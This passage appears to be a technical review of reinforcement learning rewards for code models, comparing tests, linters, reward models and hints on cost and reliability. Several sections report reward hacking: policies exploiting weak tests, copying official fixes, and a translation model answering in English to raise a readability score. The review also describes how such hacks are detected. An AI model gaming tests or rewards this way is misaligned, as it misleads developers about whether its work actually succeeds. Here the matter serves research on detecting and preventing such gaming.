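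For command-line tasks, the reference solution has to score 1 in all five trials, and a script that does nothing has to score 0 in all five. Most static rewards would fail the second requirement, since a file that does nothing parses, compiles in many languages and has no security flaws. The team also ran an adversarial agent that tried to pass with inadequate solutions, and removed every task it exploited.

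The team also discarded terminal tasks that a strong model failed to solve in a fixed number of attempts, though it acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is faulty. This filter removes some of the tasks on which success is rarest, whether or not they are sound. It suits a developer with millions of tasks better than one with a few hundred.

### Which drift starts sooner and which is easier to see

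Drift under a static reward can start with the first updates, because most groups contain programs that differ in tidiness and the policy can always write shorter or simpler code. Exploiting tests usually takes longer, because the policy has to produce a successful exploit before training can reinforce it. With 320 rollouts per update, an exploit that appears once in 1,000 programs would turn up within about three updates on average, and one that appears once in a million would take about 3,000. Weak tests are an exception, since they can accept ordinary wrong programs from the first update. Yao et al. and Ouyang et al. each trained the same models with both kinds of reward, but neither study reports when drift began, so the order could differ in a particular run.

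Drift under a static-check reward is easier to detect if the policy already has a reasonable success rate. Running tests on a sample of programs is enough, as long as the tests aren't part of the reward. In Yao and colleagues' APPS+ experiment, this would have shown that the smallest model's count of working programs fell from 102 to 23.

The same check works poorly when success is rare, because the success rate has little room to fall. If it drops from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 2,400 programs from each of the two versions of the model for the difference to be twice its standard error. The developer can detect the problem with far fewer programs by measuring program length, the share of trivial programs and the share that pass at least one test.

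Test exploitation is harder to see because the training reward looks like success. New hidden tests for the same problems can expose programs that only handle the inputs used in training. In one setting, Deng and colleagues counted a program as an exploit if it passed every example in the problem statement but none of the other tests. This strict rule avoids counting a real algorithm that fails on some edge cases as an exploit, but it also misses any exploit that happens to pass even one other test.

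Hidden tests can't expose a copied solution, because the official fix will pass any fair test. Detecting copying requires a record of what the agent did, or new tasks with no existing solution to find. Language models have difficulty spotting hacks in such records. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models available in January 2026 on 517 synthetic records, of which 249 contained no hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each record separately and 63% when it could compare several, on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Models had more trouble with hacks that required understanding the code's purpose than with those visible in its form.

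Adding tests helps only if the new tests are correct. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others asserted the opposite of what the function should do. Using these tests without first checking them against the reference fix would have caused correct programs to be rejected.

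## What each reward costs

A static check doesn't run the program, so it should use less compute than a test suite. How much it saves overall depends on the rest of the training run, because each update involves generating the rollouts, scoring them and changing the model's parameters. Before training starts, the developer also needs tests and, for repository tasks, an environment in which the project runs.

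If scoring takes a fraction v of the time for an update, eliminating it makes training faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − v)

A reward that takes no time to compute would make training 1.11 times as fast if scoring currently takes a tenth of training time, and twice as fast if it takes half.

### Short Python programs

Ouyang and colleagues measured 29.3 seconds per rollout when they trained DiffuCoder on tests, and 26.5 seconds when they trained it on Pylint's score. Generation probably took most of the remaining time, since the model makes 256 passes over the text with either reward. The 9.4% saving allows about 10% more rollouts in the same time, which is too small a gain to decide between the two rewards.

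Even this saving is uncertain. With Dream-Coder, training on tests alone took 26.5 seconds, the same as DiffuCoder took without tests. Adding the format and parser checks raised Dream-Coder's time to 28.8 seconds, although parsing a short program takes almost no time. Something other than the reward must have changed the timings by about two seconds. Pylint took too little time to measure. When Ouyang and colleagues added it to a mixture of format, parser and test rewards for DiffuCoder, the time went from 29.78 to 29.73 seconds.

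Wang and colleagues report that VeRPO's extra reward computation took 0.10 seconds per update, less than 0.02% of the training time, so each update must have taken more than 500 seconds. Most of that time went on rollouts and changes to the model. The 0.10 seconds covers only weighting the test results, not running the tests, which may count as part of the rollouts because the policy revises its programs after seeing the results.

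Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, timed the tests separately. They ran eight programs for each of 467 Codeforces problems, with eight tests per program, which took 516.7 seconds in total. That is 0.14 seconds per program, or 0.017 seconds per test.

A linter isn't necessarily faster than such a small test suite. Each Pylint process has to start Python, load Pylint's modules and work out what the names in the program refer to. Ruff, a linter written in Rust, starts much faster and does less of this inference. The table compares the tests, Pylint and Ruff in VeRPO's setting, where 320 rollouts with up to four programs each give at most 1,280 programs per update. It assumes 128 processor cores, 0.1 core-seconds per test, 1 core-second for Pylint and 0.05 for Ruff.

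| Check | Core-seconds per program | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| 104 tests | 10.4 | 104 seconds |
| 8 tests | 0.8 | 8 seconds |
| Pylint | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Ruff | 0.05 | 0.5 seconds |

On these assumptions, replacing the 104 tests with Pylint saves about a fifth of a 500-second update, and replacing Pylint with Ruff saves another 2%. Ruff doesn't give an overall score, so the developer would have to define one. It also misses some errors that Pylint can find by inference, such as a call to a method that an object doesn't have.

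Programs that never finish can make testing take much longer. With 104 tests and a ten-second limit on each, one infinite loop can occupy a core for 17 minutes. A pass/fail reward avoids most of this time because testing can stop at the first failure, whereas a pass rate needs every result. When success is rare, most programs may fail within the first few tests, so the pass/fail reward then takes the least compute but also provides the least signal.

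### Obtaining the tests

Zhu and colleagues also timed a 7-billion-parameter model as it wrote the eight tests for each problem. This took 979.3 seconds, or 2.1 seconds per problem, nearly twice as long as running the tests. At that rate, writing eight tests for each of the 7,436 problems in Wang and colleagues' training set would take just over four hours on one GPU, and the developer would need to do it only once.

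Making sure that the expected outputs are right takes more computation. Zhu and colleagues describe how this was done without official solutions for rStar-Coder, a large synthetic collection. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Each solution ran on at least 50 inputs, and the outputs were accepted if a majority of the solutions agreed on every input. This method takes at least 800 program runs per problem and tends to discard the most demanding tests, because the solutions disagree on them.

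GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests for KodCode, another synthetic collection. Its developers required the tests to exercise every branch of the solution, but tests that do this can still miss important cases.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each collection with a pass/fail reward. The model averaged 33.5% on four benchmarks with KodCode, 35.4% with rStar-Coder and 37.0% with DeepCoder's problems, whose tests agree with official solutions. The collections also contain different problems, so test quality may explain only part of the gap.

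### Environments for whole repositories

Repository tasks need much more preparation. *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that starts from a change already merged on GitHub. The pipeline separates the fix from its tests and restores the repository to its state before the change. It then builds a Docker container, which packages the code with the libraries and system files it needs. The test script must fail before the fix and pass after it, and an agent repairs scripts that don't.

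The Qwen Team's judge of task quality also uses model turns. In the configuration that best recognised matching tests, it took 27 turns on average and decided by a majority vote of three runs. If the average refers to a single run, each task needs about 81 turns. A group of 16 training attempts with up to 100 turns each can use 1,600 turns, so checking a task takes few turns compared with training on a faulty one.

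Static checks still need most of this preparation. A parser needs only the file, but a type checker also needs the definitions of everything the file imports. That requires the right versions of the project's packages and sometimes code that the build process generates. If a package is missing, MyPy either reports the import as an error or treats the package's types as unknown and misses real errors. A Java or Rust compiler can't finish without the project's dependencies. Ruff can run without them because it checks each file largely on its own, but this limits the errors it can find. None of these tools needs the databases, network services or sample data that some test suites use.

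Coding agents usually need a container with a working environment whatever the reward, because they run commands and tests while they work. Replacing the final test run with a linter saves only the container time for that run. A developer can do without the container only if the policy writes its patch from text alone.

### Similarity to the accepted patch

In SWE-RL (2025), the policy reads an issue and the relevant code, then writes a patch. The reward is the text similarity between this patch and the one the project accepted, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer has the wrong format. Computing it takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs neither tests nor a trained reward model. The method can use any merged change, even from a project that no longer builds.

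A reward based on similarity to a reference solution can score a wrong patch higher than a correct one. If the accepted patch contains the condition `count >= limit`, Python's standard text-comparison routine gives the wrong condition `count <= limit` a similarity of 0.93. It gives `not count < limit`, which is correct for ordinary numbers, only 0.77.

### Models that predict the test results

Another substitute is a learned reward model, which takes both the task and the code as input. Unlike a linter, it can in principle detect that a program ignores the word "distinct" in the second-largest-value problem. But its training data are programs that developers have already run against tests, so it doesn't remove the need for those runs. It also needs a GPU, and its scores can become unreliable as the policy changes, as in the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed with AceCodeRM.

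The table lists four such models. For the first three, accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failure.

| Model | Input | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler | Problem and program | 52,574 pairs of programs | 88% |
| SWE-RM | Agent's full attempt and patch | About 100,000 attempts | 75 to 78% |
| R2E-Gym's verifier | Agent's full attempt and patch | 3,321 attempts | 73 to 76% for a later version |
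| RM-RF | Source file, its tests and a new test | 22,285 tests | F1 score of 0.69 |

**CodeScaler.** Zhu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary test rewards, then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. The reward model learns to give the passing program in each pair the higher score. If r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, it estimates the probability that the first program is better as

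1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Zhu and colleagues also added examples in which a program answers a different problem, so that the model couldn't ignore the task. During policy training, code that doesn't parse gets a reward of 0, and all other code gets a positive reward.

Trained on DeepCoder's problems, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 38.6% on the four benchmarks with CodeScaler's scores as the reward and 37.0% with tests. A 14-billion-parameter policy averaged 43.4% and 39.1%, respectively. Smaller reward models need less compute, but with the 8-billion-parameter policy, a 4-billion-parameter version roughly matched the tests, at 37.2%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version did worse than them, at 35.4%. Adding 20,000 new problems without tests raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average from 38.6% to 39.6%.

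CodeScaler took 146.1 seconds on one GPU to score the 3,736 programs in the timing experiment, or 0.04 seconds each. Zhu and colleagues describe it as about ten times faster than the test-based method, but that comparison includes the time spent writing the tests. If the tests already exist, CodeScaler is about 3.5 times faster, and the tests can run on cheaper processors.

The accuracy figure is less reassuring when success is rare. If CodeScaler ranks 88% of pairs correctly within a group of ten programs, only one of which works, it will on average score about one of the nine failing programs above the working one. Each training pair also requires a success and a failure on the same problem, so the problems that the policy never solved, where a substitute for tests would be most useful, contributed no pairs.

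In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time, to judge attempts at repository tasks. The model reads everything the agent did and the final patch, then predicts YES or NO. The reward is the probability of YES relative to NO. They collected more than 400,000 attempts, used tests to label them, and kept about 100,000. They too discarded tasks that no attempt had solved.

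SWE-RM's accuracy of 75 to 78% is measured across attempts at all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some of that accuracy could come from recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help rank attempts at the same task.

A policy trained on tests alone solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on tests plus SWE-RM's score solved 54.8%. Training on SWE-RM alone improved the policy faster at first but ended with a weaker result than the combination. On four other benchmarks, SWE-RM alone finished within 1.3 percentage points of tests alone. The combination doesn't reduce testing, since every attempt still goes through the test suite.

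A reward model trained on too few labelled attempts can work much worse than tests alone. With a reward model trained on only 5,000 attempts, the policy scored 10 to 21% on those four benchmarks, compared with 18.5 to 33.3% when tests were the only reward. A reward model can also be good at choosing among finished attempts and still cause problems in training. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that improved this choice by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other, whose scores separated successes from failures less well and matched the real success rates poorly.

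Training SWE-RM took about 20 hours on four machines with H100 GPUs, and two A100 GPUs are enough to run it. It accepts inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Earlier models commonly had a limit of 32,000 tokens, which would have covered only 12.5% of the attempts Shum and colleagues wanted to score.

**R2E-Gym's paired verifiers.** R2E-Gym pairs a model that reads the attempt, within a 32,000-token limit, with a verifier that runs generated tests. According to Shum and colleagues, combining the two kinds of verifier makes it easier to choose the best of several finished attempts. They tested later versions of both on 32 attempts per task by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. Choosing by generated tests raised this to 54.6%, compared with 53.2% for the model that reads attempts and 62.0% for SWE-RM. Running the generated tests still requires a container,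 so the pair doesn't remove the need for environments.

*RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the effort of writing tests with a model that predicts whether a new unit test will run correctly, cover more of the code and catch more planted bugs. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.69 across the three predictions. On separate projects, most of its scores were between 0.54 and 0.68.

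A 22-billion-parameter version evaluated all the samples in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days. But the model's errors can be large. It predicted that 27% of the tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash would be useful, but only 8% were. Bruches and colleagues haven't yet used the model's predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### A budget for a short-task run

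We can estimate the cost of a run like Wang and colleagues' from their set-up, which used eight GPUs and took 500 seconds per update. The estimate assumes 200 updates, prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $0.05 per core-hour, and the same test times as before.

- The GPUs run for 222 GPU-hours, which costs $667.
- The tests use 740 core-hours, which costs $37.

A static check that took no time would save the $37. It would also save the GPUs up to 104 seconds of waiting for test results per update, worth another $139. Together, these savings are a quarter of the $704 total. If the software generates other rollouts while the tests run, the GPUs rarely wait, and the saving falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that every rollout uses all four attempts. With one program per rollout, the tests would cost a quarter as much.

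Wang and colleagues' problems came with tests. Having a model write 104 tests for each problem, at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured, would add about 56 GPU-hours, or $169, not including the cost of any checks on the tests' quality.

### A budget for a repository run

For a repository run, Shum and colleagues used 64 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task. Over an assumed 100 updates, that makes 102,400 attempts. The table also assumes the following:

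- Each update takes an hour on 64 GPUs, at $3 per GPU-hour.
- Each attempt spends 20 minutes in a container, and its final tests take two more minutes, at $0.20 per container-hour.
- The run uses 2,000 tasks, and each working environment costs $2 to build, including failed builds.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 6,400 GPU-hours | $19,200 |
| Containers during the attempts | 34,133 hours | $6,827 |
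| Building environments | 2,000 tasks | $4,000 |
| Final tests | 3,413 hours | $683 |

The final tests account for about 2% of the $30,710 total. Running each task's tests 50 times beforehand to find flaky ones, as one project described earlier did, would cost another $667, almost as much as the final tests.

A reward model might not be cheaper than these tests. If SWE-RM takes five seconds on two GPUs to score an attempt, scoring all the attempts in this run costs about $850. Building such a model from scratch costs far more, since Shum and colleagues collected about four times as many attempts as this run would use. The containers for those attempts would cost about $27,000 at the same prices, so a new reward model is worth the money only for a developer who already has the attempts or plans many runs.

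A slower test suite could change this comparison. If the final tests took 30 minutes instead of two, they would cost $10,240, about a quarter of the new total, and avoiding them would save much more.

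## Combining tests and static checks in one reward

Once a developer has tests and an environment to run them in, adding a linter takes very little extra time. In the earlier estimate for short Python programs, Ruff would add about half a second to a 500-second update. Combining the two scores into one reward is harder. The formula determines whether a tidy failing program can outscore an untidy correct one, and whether a group of programs that all fail gives any signal.

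### Four formulas

Let T be a program's test score, either pass/fail or a pass rate, and let L be its static score. Both lie between 0 and 1.

A weighted sum gives the static score a fixed share a of the reward:

R = (1 − a)T + aL

A gate pays static credit only to programs that pass every test:

R = T + aL if T = 1, and R = T otherwise

A ranking puts every passing program above every failing one and uses the static score to order the programs within each class. With a constant c between 0 and 1,

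R = 1 + cL if T = 1, and R = cL otherwise

A failing program gets at most c and a passing program gets at least 1. The execution ladders described earlier use the same idea, with stages such as compiling and running in place of L.

A schedule starts as a weighted sum and withdraws the static credit during training. If t is the number of updates so far and the credit ends at update N, a simple version is

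a = a₀(1 − t/N) until update N, and a = 0 afterwards

| Formula | Signal when every rollout fails |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes, if the static scores differ |
| Gate | No, unless the pass rates differ |
| Ranking | Yes, if the static scores differ |
| Schedule | As for the weighted sum, but only from tests after update N |

The gate helps at the other extreme, when every program in a group passes the tests. Test results alone then give no signal, but the gate still lets training favour the tidier programs.

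### How large the static weight can be

Weighting the test pass rate and the lint score equally can give a failing program a higher reward than a correct one. A failing program with a 40% pass rate and a perfect lint score gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70, while a correct program with a lint score of 0.3 gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

To rule this out for all programs, compare the worst correct program with the best failing one. The worst correct program has a static score of 0, so its reward is 1 − a. The best failing program has a static score of 1 and a pass rate of q, the highest possible short of full success, so its reward is (1 − a)q + a. The correct program wins if

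1 − a > (1 − a)q + a

which rearranges to

a < (1 − q)/(2 − q)

If a failing program can score at most q = 0.9 on the tests, the static weight must be below about 0.09 to keep its total reward below that of any passing program. With m equally weighted tests, the best failing program passes m − 1 of them, and the limit becomes 1/(m + 1). Wang and colleagues' training set averages 104 tests per problem, which puts the limit below 0.01. With a pass/fail test reward, q = 0, so any static weight below one half works.

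The worst case is realistic, since the short correct program in the second-largest-value example had a Pylint score of 0. A developer who knows that correct programs never score that low can use a higher static weight. For the pair of programs above, any static weight below about 0.46 would rank the correct one first.

### Why a small weight can still dominate

The limit ensures that correct programs get higher rewards, but it doesn't control how much each score influences the updates. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely GRPO's advantage follows each part of a summed reward. If the parts are uncorrelated with one another, a part's correlation with the advantage in a very large group is

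(standard deviation of the part) / (standard deviation of the total)

where the part's standard deviation includes its weight. Take pass/fail tests with a 0.1% success rate, and lint scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. With equal weights, the advantage has a correlation of 0.95 with the lint score and only 0.30 with the test result. Reducing the static weight to 0.09 swaps the two figures.

In small groups, however, the weight on static credit often makes no difference. When no program in a group passes, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight, as explained earlier. At this success rate, that happens in about 99% of groups of ten. In these groups, a schedule that gradually lowers the weight has no effect until the weight reaches zero, when static credit loses all its influence.

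Leaving out the division makes the weight matter again. With a ranking constant c of 0.1, a typical lint-only advantage is about 0.01, compared with 0.9 for one success among ten. But if the run has no successes, an optimiser such as AdamW rescales the small lint gradients into steps of ordinary size, unless something else in the loss outweighs them. Once successes appear, their larger gradients should dominate. Without the division, a small weight on the static checks might therefore reduce their influence automatically as successes appear, though no experiment described here tests this.

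Ichihara and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for accurate and readable translations into Japanese. The readability score penalised difficult Japanese words, and the model learned to raise it by answering in English. To prevent this, they normalise each reward separately before adding them, so that each has about the same influence. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method that also normalises the sum across the batch. In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code.

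Giving each reward equal influence is a poor goal when one of them is a lint score and success is rare, because separate normalisation would enlarge small differences in lint score even in groups that contain a success. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four training runs with variants of this approach, none of which beat a baseline that gated its extra rewards on correctness. It concludes that such rewards should depend on correctness and not be normalised alongside it. The evidence is weak because one run was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

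### The mixtures in the diffusion study

Ouyang and colleagues added static rewards to the test reward when they trained their two diffusion models on hard problems. The table gives the resulting scores in percent.

| Added to the test reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
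| Format | 48.0 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
| Format, parser | 53.0 | 10.7 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| Format, parser, similarity | 49.6 | 8.4 | 70.9 | 9.3 |
| Format, parser, Pylint | 54.1 | 10.8 | 70.3 | 3.9 |
| All four | 53.9 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 11.1 |

Every reward mixture lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score, from 14.9% to between 8.4% and 10.8%. The full mixture raised Dream-Coder's LiveCodeBench score from 3.6% to 11.1% but gave that model its lowest HumanEval score. Some mixtures made programs longer without making them more accurate.

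Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra rewards interfere when the test reward is already informative, as for DiffuCoder, and help when it is too sparse, as for Dream-Coder. But DiffuCoder's test reward stayed near zero in their own training curves, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Dream-Coder's improvement also can't be credited to linting, since the mixture with Pylint but not similarity reached only 3.9%, compared with 8.1% for the format reward alone. Even 11.1% is well below the roughly 20% that other researchers measured for the released model.

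The format and parser rewards soon neared their maximum while the test reward stayed low, so these two easy rewards came to dominate the total. The similarity and Pylint rewards raised the total further, but the share of working programs hardly changed.

A reward that every program in a group receives can make up most of the total reward without affecting the updates, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The easy rewards still affect the updates when a few programs miss them. For example, a program with a syntax error loses both the parser reward and the Pylint reward.

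In a hypothetical group of ten programs, one doesn't parse, eight parse but fail every test, and one is correct. Each program that parses has a Pylint reward of 0.7. The table shows the effect by comparing the advantages under standard GRPO for tests alone with those for a plain sum of the format, parser, Pylint and test rewards.

| Program | Total reward | Advantage, sum | Advantage, tests alone |
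|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 1.0 | −2.6 | −0.33 |
| Parses, fails the tests (each of eight) | 2.7 | +0.1 | −0.33 |
| Correct | 3.7 | +1.7 | +3 |

The program with the syntax error now has the largest advantage in the group by magnitude. The correct program's advantage falls by almost half, and training makes the eight wrong programs slightly more likely instead of less likely.

### Adding code quality to tests

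A mixture is easier to justify when the static check measures something that the developer also wants. Yao and colleagues call their mixture ReaL, and its reward is

R = α × (quality reward) + (1 − α) × (pass rate)

with −1 for code that doesn't run. Their experiments with each reward alone had given clean programs that often failed, or working programs that were often insecure. The table compares the mixture with training on tests alone.

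| Benchmark | Parameters | Works, tests alone | Works, mixture | Works and is clean, tests alone | Works and is clean, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS+ | 0.5 billion | 25.0% | 30.6% | 7.5% | 29.1% |
| APPS+ | 3 billion | 56.1% | 55.5% | 11.4% | 52.4% |
| APPS+ | 7 billion | 66.7% | 66.7% | 12.1% | 62.0% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5 billion | 73.2% | 58.5% | 8.5% | 39.6% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3 billion | 76.8% | 73.8% | 20.7% | 60.4% |
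| SecCodePLT+ | 7 billion | 78.0% | 75.6% | 28.7% | 61.6% |
| SafeSQL | 0.5 billion | 77.6% | 76.5% | 2.4% | 69.4% |
| SafeSQL | 3 billion | 85.9% | 84.7% | 5.9% | 84.7% |
| SafeSQL | 7 billion | 87.1% | 85.9% | 3.5% | 85.9% |

Combining tests and static checks in one reward greatly increased the share of programs that both worked and were clean, usually with little loss of correctness. On APPS+, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 66.7% of the problems with or without the combined reward, but 62.0% of its programs both worked and were clean with it, compared with 12.1% without it.

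For functional correctness alone, the mixture did better than tests in one of nine cases, tied in one and did worse in seven. The improvement came from the smallest model on APPS+, which wrote 159 working programs with the mixture and 130 with tests. Its initial success rate was only 19.7%, so the quality reward might have helped by providing a denser signal. But it started even lower on SecCodePLT+, at 12.8%, and there it did 14.6 points worse with the mixture than with tests.

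Yao and colleagues also tried replacing the security analyser with tests for security flaws. The 7-billion-parameter model then solved 63.4% of the SecCodePLT+ problems, compared with 75.6% when trained with the analyser. The analyser-trained model also scored higher on security, but this is less surprising because the same analyser did the scoring.

### Penalising the tokens responsible

A linter usually reports where a problem is, but a single reward for the whole program discards that information. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) use these locations to assign rewards to individual tokens. They train with PPO, which can handle a different reward at every token.

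A grammar checker flags tokens that break Python's syntax as the policy writes them. When the program is complete, Ruff lints it, and the software maps each message back to the tokens responsible. A test result can't be traced to particular tokens, so the software spreads it evenly over the code. A fourth reward compares how values flow between variables in the program and in a reference solution. The weights are 0.7 for tests and 0.1 each for syntax, linting and data flow.

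If these were rewards for whole programs, the static weight would be 0.3. That weight is safe with a pass/fail test reward, but with a pass rate it would be safe only if every failing program passed at most about 57% of its tests. Applying the rewards at the token level complicates this comparison. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues list correcting a length bias in the rewards as future work.

After training on 5,000 examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on a version with more tests. The experiment compares the model only before and after training, so it can't isolate the effect of the linter or of assigning rewards to tokens. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues say that ablations (runs with one part removed) are still needed. Tests had seven times the linter's weight, so they could account for most of the gain.

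The second experiment is closer to the problem of rare success. The same model wrote programs for a simulated robot, and the reward gave a weight of 0.8 to the simulator's feedback and 0.1 each to syntax and linting. Before training, the model completed none of 80 tasks, and 77 programs failed with a Python error. Training reduced these errors to 11 and raised the number of completed tasks to 14. Static checks should be most useful in this situation, where basic errors stop almost every program before its logic matters. But this experiment, like the first, had no run without static checks for comparison.

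Yang and colleagues tested whether locating errors helps training on React apps. Both versions of the training used the same overall rewards, but one also penalized lines flagged by the compiler, the linter or a language model that judged the code. A flagged line got the full penalty, and the three lines on either side got smaller penalties the farther they were from it. With these penalties, more than 80% of the apps compiled by step 40, while ordinary GRPO didn't approach that rate until about step 90. This was a single run, and the compile rate doesn't measure whether an app does its task.

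They recommend keeping the local penalties small compared with the reward for the overall result, which applies the ranking idea to tokens. In their mathematics experiments, a correct answer had a weight of 3 and the scores for individual steps had a weight of 0.5.

### Two small trials with partial credit

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined a security check with an execution ladder. When they tested existing models on APPS+, about a quarter of the failing programs produced no output, often because they computed an answer without printing it. Their functional score therefore rewards a program for printing anything at all:

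| Result | Functional score |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of m tests | 0.6 + 0.4k/m |

The reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. The weight of 0.4 is far too large to guarantee that correct programs get higher rewards than incorrect ones. A program that prints the wrong answer but has no security warnings gets 0.76, while a correct program with a security score of 0.3 gets 0.72.

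Each trained version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was tested on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid syntax for 12 of them, compared with 9 after supervised fine-tuning alone. It passed at least one test on one problem, while the other versions passed none. Bandit found no security issues in any program, so the security score was the same for every version. The best version also started from a model that had already been through a round of reinforcement learning, so the partial credit may not explain its small lead.

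In a follow-up, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) used 100 problems and switched the reward from pass/fail to partial credit during training. The model wrote valid syntax for 63% of the problems and passed at least one test on 9%. With partial credit from the start, only 27% of its programs had valid syntax, and with pass/fail throughout, it did worse than after supervised fine-tuning.

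This schedule adds partial credit instead of withdrawing it, so it doesn't test the one described above. The nearest evidence on withdrawal comes from the runs that switched from pass rates to pass/fail, but their early reward also came from tests. Whether early static credit helps a model reach its first successes is still untested.

### Whether static credit should wait for success

Masud and colleagues recommend keeping execution as the main reward for code generation wherever tests are available. They warn against weighted sums that let a good proxy score make up for failed tests, and suggest using test results to gate, calibrate or filter the proxies. But fixed weighted sums were common in the work they surveyed, and few papers reported putting the rewards on a common scale before adding them.

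Their main example of a gate is Posterior-GRPO, since renamed ReCode. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a reward model to judge the reasoning that a policy writes before its code. The policy gets credit for good reasoning only if its program passes every test:

R = format + pass/fail + (reasoning score, if the program passes)

After training with the reasoning score, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 58.5% across several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% without it. Over the first 500 steps, multiplying the score by the pass rate as a softer gate did worse than the strict gate, and adding the score to every program's reward did worst. With addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated.

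Liu and colleagues found a similar problem. When one reward was much easier to earn than another, models often optimized for the easier one even when it had a much smaller weight. In mathematics experiments with rewards for correctness and brevity, giving the easier reward only after the harder one reached a threshold worked better than changing the weights.

These results support a gate when the policy already succeeds fairly often. Fan and colleagues' model started at 88.4% on HumanEval, and the score they gated came from a learned model, which may be easier to exploit than a linter. When every program fails, a strict gate gives no credit for static checks. Even at a 1% success rate, only about 0.4% of groups of ten programs contain at least two passing programs whose static scores can be compared. The gate prevents a linter from rewarding tidy programs that fail the tests, but rewards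 from the tests remain sparse.

A lower threshold would help a little. For example, the software could give static credit to programs that pass at least one test, which happens more often than full success. An execution ladder, which penalises compiler errors most, then crashes, then failed tests, can also supply a signal for programs that fail the gate. Fan and colleagues combined their gate with such a ladder. After 400 steps, the combination scored 27.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.3% for the gate alone and 24.1% for the ladder alone. These percentages match 45, 42 and 40 solved problems out of 166. The combination showed no gain on the hardest problems.

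A ranking or a small static weight gives a signal even when every program fails, but placing correct programs above incorrect ones matters only in groups that contain a correct program. In the other groups, the policy learns to write programs with higher static scores, which helps only if those programs are closer to working. Masud and colleagues recommend measuring how well a proxy's ranking agrees with the real results and watching for the two to diverge during training. This comparison needs some successes, although pass rates would allow a rough check if some programs passed some of their tests.

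## Making success less rare

A developer can keep the test reward and help the policy write some programs that pass, instead of adding a static score. The developer can give the policy part of a solution as a hint, start with easier tasks, or draw more samples. Self-distillation, a newer method, uses error messages from failed programs to train the policy.

### Revealing part of the solution

A hint is part of a known correct solution that the policy sees during training but not during evaluation. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. It writes a complete solution about once in 1,000 attempts, but if a hint supplies the first eight steps, it succeeds one time in four.

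*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a curriculum. The policy first completes only the end of a reference solution. As it improves, the starting point moves back until the policy writes the whole program. In the ten-step example, a policy that has mastered the last two steps still has a 50% chance of success when the hint becomes one step shorter, so the tests still provide a training signal.

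A left-to-right model needs its hint at the beginning, but a diffusion model can fill gaps anywhere. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of hint when they trained DiffuCoder on hard problems:

- Left-to-right hints reveal the beginning of the solution.
- Random hints reveal tokens scattered throughout it.
- Syntax-tree hints reveal whole units, such as statements.

The table gives the scores in percent, always measured without hints.

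| Hint | Share revealed | Tests, HumanEval | Tests, LiveCodeBench | Pylint, HumanEval | Pylint, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.9 | 14.9 | 67.1 | 15.5 |
| Left-to-right | 25% | 63.8 | 16.0 | 56.9 | 13.8 |
| Left-to-right | 50% | 68.9 | 15.0 | 61.8 | 14.1 |
| Left-to-right | 75% | 66.5 | 15.5 | 68.3 | 14.4 |
| Random | 25% | 68.1 | 16.3 | 67.7 | 14.6 |
| Random | 50% | 54.5 | 14.7 | 40.4 | 16.2 |
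| Random | 75% | 53.3 | 16.0 | 32.1 | 16.2 |
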